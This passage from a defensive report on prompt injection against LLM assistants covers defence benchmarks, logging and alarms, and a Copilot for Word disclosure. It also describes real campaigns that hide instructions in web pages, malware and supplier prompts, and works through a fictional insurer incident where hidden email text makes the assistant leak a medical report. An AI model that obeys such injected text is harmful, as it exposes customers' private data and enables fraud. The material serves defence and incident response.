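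The table shows Lim and colleagues' averages for the standard attack across the same three models and four settings. They count an attack as successful if it sends something to a destination the user never named.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 30.5% |
| Spotlighting | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| A detector | 33.2% | 6.0% |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 1.6% |
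| ROPE | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 0.0% |

SPILLWAY kept an impressive 97% of the undefended agents' usefulness, but its makers ran the comparison, and they mostly let each agent's own small model set ROPE's rules. In a separate comparison with the stronger model chosen by ROPE's makers, ROPE still let some attacks through in three of seven settings. One of SPILLWAY's deletion rules matches the exact format of the standard attack, but the destination check alone also stopped every attack on the one model where Lim and colleagues tried it. They also replayed attacks that other researchers had optimised against different defences, and at most 1.4% succeeded in any set they reported as an average or held-out test. None of these tests used an attack adapted to SPILLWAY itself.

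Neither system would reliably stop the customer with the flooded kitchen, who is a legitimate recipient of the reply. ROPE allows every action that only reads data, and it doesn't normally restrict the wording of a letter. CaMeL could stop this theft, because its tags can also record who may read each value. Limiting the search to one claim could also stop it, and is far easier to build.

### How far to rely on the model

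Researchers and security specialists disagree about whether better training can make the remaining risk tolerable. Yang and colleagues note that many people consider training the most reliable defence because it builds the protection into the model. Training also requires no redesign of the assistant, and it could help with harm that checks on actions often miss, such as a false policy limit in the text of a letter. Attack success rates have fallen quickly in newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, and insurers already tolerate some fraud elsewhere in their business.

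Willison rejects products that catch 95% or even 99% of attacks, because an attacker's whole job is to find the ones that get through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Red Hat compares detectors to firewalls in front of badly written websites. The firewalls can catch known attacks but don't make the websites secure.

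Willison's standard comes from flaws such as SQL injection, where a complete fix takes little effort and there is no good reason to let even 1% of attacks succeed. No such fix exists for an assistant that has to act on what it reads. External limits can also fail when people write the wrong policy or overlook a permitted service. But an organisation can inspect and correct a policy, whereas a low attack success rate may rise when attackers try a new kind of attack.

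According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC would advise against some uses of language models altogether. Organisations make similar decisions about people. A company may trust a new receptionist completely and still not let them move its pension fund.

The teams can resolve much of their disagreement by asking how much harm a single successful injection would do and whether anyone could undo it. A clumsy or misleading sentence in a draft does little harm if a handler reads the draft, so the insurer can rely on a well-trained model there. If a neighbour reads a medical report, nobody can undo the disclosure, so the insurer should limit each search to one claim, however well the model scores. Changes to an approved amount should wait for a handler, who can see where the new figure came from. The insurer should reject any proposal to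 let the assistant release payments by itself based on an email.

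## Watching a live deployment and responding to incidents

Even if the insurer takes this advice and limits each search to one claim, the limit could stop working if a developer rewrote the search code or added a tool that bypassed it. The insurer therefore needs a way to notice when a control fails, and records good enough to work out what happened.

### What to record

| What to record | What it helps to establish later |
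|---|---|
| The full context for every call to the model | Whether hostile text or another customer's details reached the model |
| The source of each part of the context, such as a sender or a file | Who wrote the text that caused the problem |
| The model's full output, with any reasoning the provider supplies | What the model wrote, which may differ from what the handler sent |
| Every tool call, with its inputs and results | What the assistant read or changed |
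| Failed and refused tool calls | Whether someone tried and failed before succeeding |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and tools, and settings such as temperature | Whether the teams can rerun the request under the same conditions |
| The handler's name and permissions, and what they approved or sent | Whether the data left the company |

If the insurer saved only the customer's email and the finished letter, an analyst couldn't tell whether the mention of the neighbour's broken wrist came from the file search or from fine-tuning. The insurer should also keep the email in its original form, because the copy in the model's context doesn't show which text was white.

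Refused calls are worth keeping, even though a refusal means that the control worked. An attacker who is still refining an email will often cause several refusals before succeeding, and these may be the only warning.

Every log should use the same identifier for a given request. An analyst who finds a strange change in the claims database can then look up the context that led to it.

### The logs as a target

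Storing all this costs little. If a context averages 30,000 tokens, or about 120 kilobytes of text, and the insurer writes 1,000 letters a week with three or four model calls each, the contexts take up less than 500 megabytes a week. Privacy is a better reason to store less. Together AI's leak came from a store of saved prompts, and within a year this log would hold medical reports from thousands of claims in one place, outside the claims database and its access rules.

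Deleting the logs early reduces that danger but can destroy evidence. The attackers who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 had first got into an employee's computer in June, so an organisation that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost the records of how a similar attack began.

The insurer could keep two logs. One would hold the times, identifiers, versions, claim numbers and tool names for a year or more. The other would hold the full contexts, encrypted, for perhaps 90 days, and anyone who opened one would have to record a reason. Staff would need a way to exempt particular contexts from deletion during an investigation. Neither log should contain passwords or login keys.

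### Which alarms are useful

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 emails a week and about four of them cause a refused search by accident, perhaps because a customer quotes an old claim number. An alarm for every refusal would go off by accident about four times a week. An alarm for two refusals in a row from the same sender would go off by accident about once in 14 months, if the accidents were independent (0.004 × 0.004 × 1,000 = 0.016 a week). False alarms would probably be more frequent than that, because a customer who quotes the wrong number once may well do it again, but they should still be rare enough for someone to investigate every alarm.

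Another alarm can go off when the assistant tries to contact an unfamiliar destination, such as an email address that isn't on file or a server it has never used. An alarm that checks only the server's name would have missed the Copilot attacks that went through Bing, so the insurer should log the whole web address and flag any that are unusually long or contain text from a claim file. For requests that leave from the provider's computers, as in ShadowLeak, the insurer needs the provider's records.

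Canaries, the planted strings that prove a leak when they turn up elsewhere, produce very few false alarms. The insurer could add several invented claims to the live database, each with an invented medical report. No handler has a reason to open them, so an alarm should go off if text from one enters a model's context. This would probably catch someone collecting medical reports in bulk, but not the customer with the flooded kitchen, who wants one particular report.

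Comparing output with a measured baseline is better for detecting a change in the model's behaviour than for detecting a single attack. Suppose handlers normally discard 40 of 1,000 drafts a week. A count of 60 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten years, so it is worth investigating. The provider may have changed the model, or a developer may have edited the system prompt. But an attack that stole one medical report would barely change the count.

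### Who sets the baseline and who answers

The data scientists should set the baseline, because they know how much the model's behaviour varies from run to run. They need to measure the baseline over a period whose outputs someone has checked, or they could record an attack in progress as normal. They should also ask the claims handlers what else affects the figures. A cold snap brings hundreds of claims for burst pipes, many from the same buildings, so the assistant will open more files per letter that week even if nothing is wrong.

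The security team should answer any alarm that could mean theft, since it already has people on duty. The data scientists can investigate a slow rise in discarded drafts the next morning. Each alarm needs a named person who may switch off the assistant's tools without asking a manager.

### Changes that should trigger a retest

A new model version, an edited system prompt, a new set of fine-tuning letters and an extra tool can each invalidate an earlier test result. Most organisations already have a process for approving software changes, but people may skip it when they edit a prompt because it seems like editing a document. The insurer should treat all four changes as security events. Somebody should record what changed, the teams should rerun the injection and leakage tests before release, and the developers should keep the old version ready to restore.

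The amount of testing can depend on the change. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt might need only the automated tests, while adding a tool that opens a new set of files needs new test attacks and a new row on the map. The data scientists should remeasure the baseline afterwards.

Some changes come from the provider, so the insurer should ask it to keep the insurer on a fixed model version where possible and to give notice before withdrawing that version. The data scientists can also send the same set of test requests every night. Because answers vary between runs, they should compare rates over several nights instead of looking for identical text.

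### The Word disclosure

A vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot for Word shows why a fix needs the same treatment as any other change. Håkon Måløy describes it in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post on the Norwegian blog En Klype Salt. If an employee used a document with hidden instructions as source material, Copilot could alter the document it was writing and copy the instructions into it. Using that new document as a source could then have the same effect on the next one, even if the attacker's original was gone.

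| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed it and began work on a fix |
| 3 April | Microsoft released the first fix, as part of a new editing feature |
| 9 April | Måløy found that the original wording no longer worked, but an attack with a new aim, altering financial figures, did |
| 14 July | Microsoft released a second fix, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
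| 15 July | Måløy repeated the attack, including its spread to new documents, on the even newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy published the finding while the attack still worked |

Måløy originally gave Microsoft 90 days but waited 144. The post describes the type of attack but leaves out the text that makes it work. Måløy published before a fix, arguing that organisations couldn't reduce a risk they didn't know about. That seems right here, because the danger comes from reusing documents, which office workers do every day.

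A tester who tried only the original wording on 9 April would have closed the case. The model upgrade may have made the attack harder, but an attack succeeded the next day, so the upgrade had not removed the vulnerability.

When Måløy published, customers had no complete remedy. Måløy advises them to treat outside documents as untrusted, to review any attached document before Copilot uses it, and to check the result before sharing it. The first precaution is probably the most useful, because a reviewer can easily miss hidden instructions. An organisation that discovers such an attack also has to look for copies of the instructions in every document that Copilot produced from the original, because deleting the original does not remove them.

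### Attacks outside the laboratory

Måløy's attack was a researcher's demonstration, like most of the known attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT. There is less evidence of real attackers using prompt injection, though more has appeared in 2026.

In August, the security company Proofpoint reported that criminals were developing injection tools and advertising them on underground forums. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools cost $150 a month and hide their instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work or that anyone has bought them. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Proofpoint also found that attackers still rely heavily on deceiving people, because it remains effective. Proofpoint sells protection against both kinds of attack, so it had little commercial reason to play down the newer one.

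Other attackers have already put injections on live websites. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. It is less certain whether the sites made any money. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions two active campaigns and financial losses, but it is an AI-generated summary and gives no amounts.

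A Russia-aligned group has used prompt injection to protect its malware. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a malicious script containing text meant to interfere with AI tools that examine code. The text mentions nuclear weapons, presumably to make the model refuse the task. Security staff who use an LLM to investigate an incident should therefore expect the evidence to contain injections, and should not give the model access to tools.

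Injected text can also come from a supplier, so an alarm that ignores text from reputable companies can miss it. In December, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse of its services and has promised to stop.

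Nobody has published a reliable count of successful attacks. Victims often don't have to report them publicly, and an organisation that doesn't save its contexts may never learn that an injection caused a leak. The small number of confirmed cases could mean that attacks are rare, that they usually fail, or that few victims can recognise them.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves began moving about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency out of Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies the accusation. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) sets out the steps of the theft, based on Binance's own report.

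In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's cryptocurrency wallets clicked on a malicious search ad and installed a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September, they offered a second engineer a job at a fake company and put malware in the coding test. On 20 October, they used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into two wallet developers' computers. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run the script that started the theft.

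The published accounts don't identify the AI tool or explain how the attackers misused it. They may have injected instructions into it, or they may have typed requests as the engineer whose computer they controlled, which would have required no injection. The tool's permissions and what its logs recorded during those nine days are also unknown. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests it had too much access, though a company might rebuild anything an intruder had touched. The theft is good evidence that attackers will use a victim's AI tools, but nobody outside Binance can say whether it involved prompt injection.

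The security executive Ori Segal calls the Binance hack the first large publicly recorded incident in which attackers used the victim's own AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, The Jerusalem Post). He argues that no other step in the attack needed a model. Ordinary precautions could therefore have stopped it at several points. For example, running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine would have contained the malware in the coding test.

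Binance was also slow to stop the theft. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that an internal alert about large transfers prompted an investigation, and Binance moved to suspend withdrawals. That couldn't stop every transfer, and staff had to build new procedures for revoking the attackers' authorisations. The last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. The insurer should find out before an incident whether it can cut off the assistant's access and how long that takes.

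Segal also points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish staff who report such mistakes. A claims handler who has sent out a neighbour's medical details may also be tempted to keep quiet.

### An incident at the claims assistant

The insurer's developers give the assistant a tool for finding photographs and scanned documents. They copy the connection settings from the old file search, including the account that can open every claim. Nobody reruns the prompt injection tests, because everyone thinks of the tool as a convenience for the claims handlers.

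On Wednesday, the customer with the flooded kitchen sends an email containing a hidden request for the neighbour's medical report. The assistant runs the ordinary search, which blocks access to the other claim. The customer receives a normal letter about the plumber's invoice, rewords the hidden request and sends it again. The second blocked attempt sets off an alarm at 17:40, but the analyst responsible for it went home at 17:30.

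At 08:10 on Thursday, a handler asks the assistant to draft a reply to a third email. This time the assistant uses the new tool and finds a scan of the medical report. The draft includes two sentences from the report, and the handler, who has 40 letters to write, sends the reply at 08:20.

**09:00, contain.** The analyst reads the alarm, looks up the sender's other requests and finds the third email, then switches off all the assistant's tools and holds every unsent letter it has drafted since Monday. Handlers go back to writing letters themselves. The handler reports remembering an odd sentence about an injury, which confirms that the letter has already gone and can't be recalled.

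**At 09:30, the team preserves the evidence.** A developer wants to delete the new tool, but waits while a data scientist saves a copy of it, along with the contexts, the tool results and the original emails, and records the model version. The provider keeps no prompts, so the insurer has the only record. The data protection officer starts a report to the regulator, which UK law generally requires within 72 hours of discovering a breach like this one, and arranges for someone to tell the neighbour.

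**10:30, reproduce.** The data scientists load the saved context into an isolated copy of the assistant, replacing the real report with an invented one. The assistant opens the report in 34 of 100 runs. When they remove the hidden paragraph and run it another 100 times, the assistant never opens the report, so the paragraph almost certainly caused the leak. A single rerun with the paragraph in place would have failed to reproduce the leak about two times in three.

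At 12:00, the analyst traces the hidden paragraph by searching the mailbox and the claim records. It is in all three emails and in a note on the customer's claim, where the assistant saved the text of an email on Wednesday. If the note had stayed there, the next handler to ask about the claim would have sent the paragraph to the model again. The analyst then checks every document that the new tool has opened since Monday. In nine legitimate requests, the tool opened a document from the wrong claim. One of the resulting letters contains a stranger's address, so the data protection officer now has a second person to contact.

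**14:00, fix.** The developers change the tool so that the application, not the model, supplies the claim number. They also replace the shared account with the handler's own permissions. The claims systems manager removes the note from the live record, and the data scientists add the three emails to their test set. The security staff change the alarm so that two refused searches stop the assistant from drafting replies to that sender, even when no analyst is at work. A rehearsal on any weekday evening would have shown that nobody was reading the alarms.

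**15:30, retest.** Colleagues who had no part in the fix write 60 new hostile emails with different wording and aims. The data scientists run each one five times, together with the three originals and a set of honest emails. The canary in the invented report never enters the context, and the honest emails still get usable replies.

**On Friday, the teams update the map.** They add a row for scanned documents, with the lead developer as its owner, and mark the tool's access to other claims as "fixed" because the tool can no longer open them. The row for customers' emails stays open, and its evidence now includes a real attack that succeeded on the third try. The insurer turns the search tools back on but leaves changes to claim records switched off until the head of claims has reviewed them.
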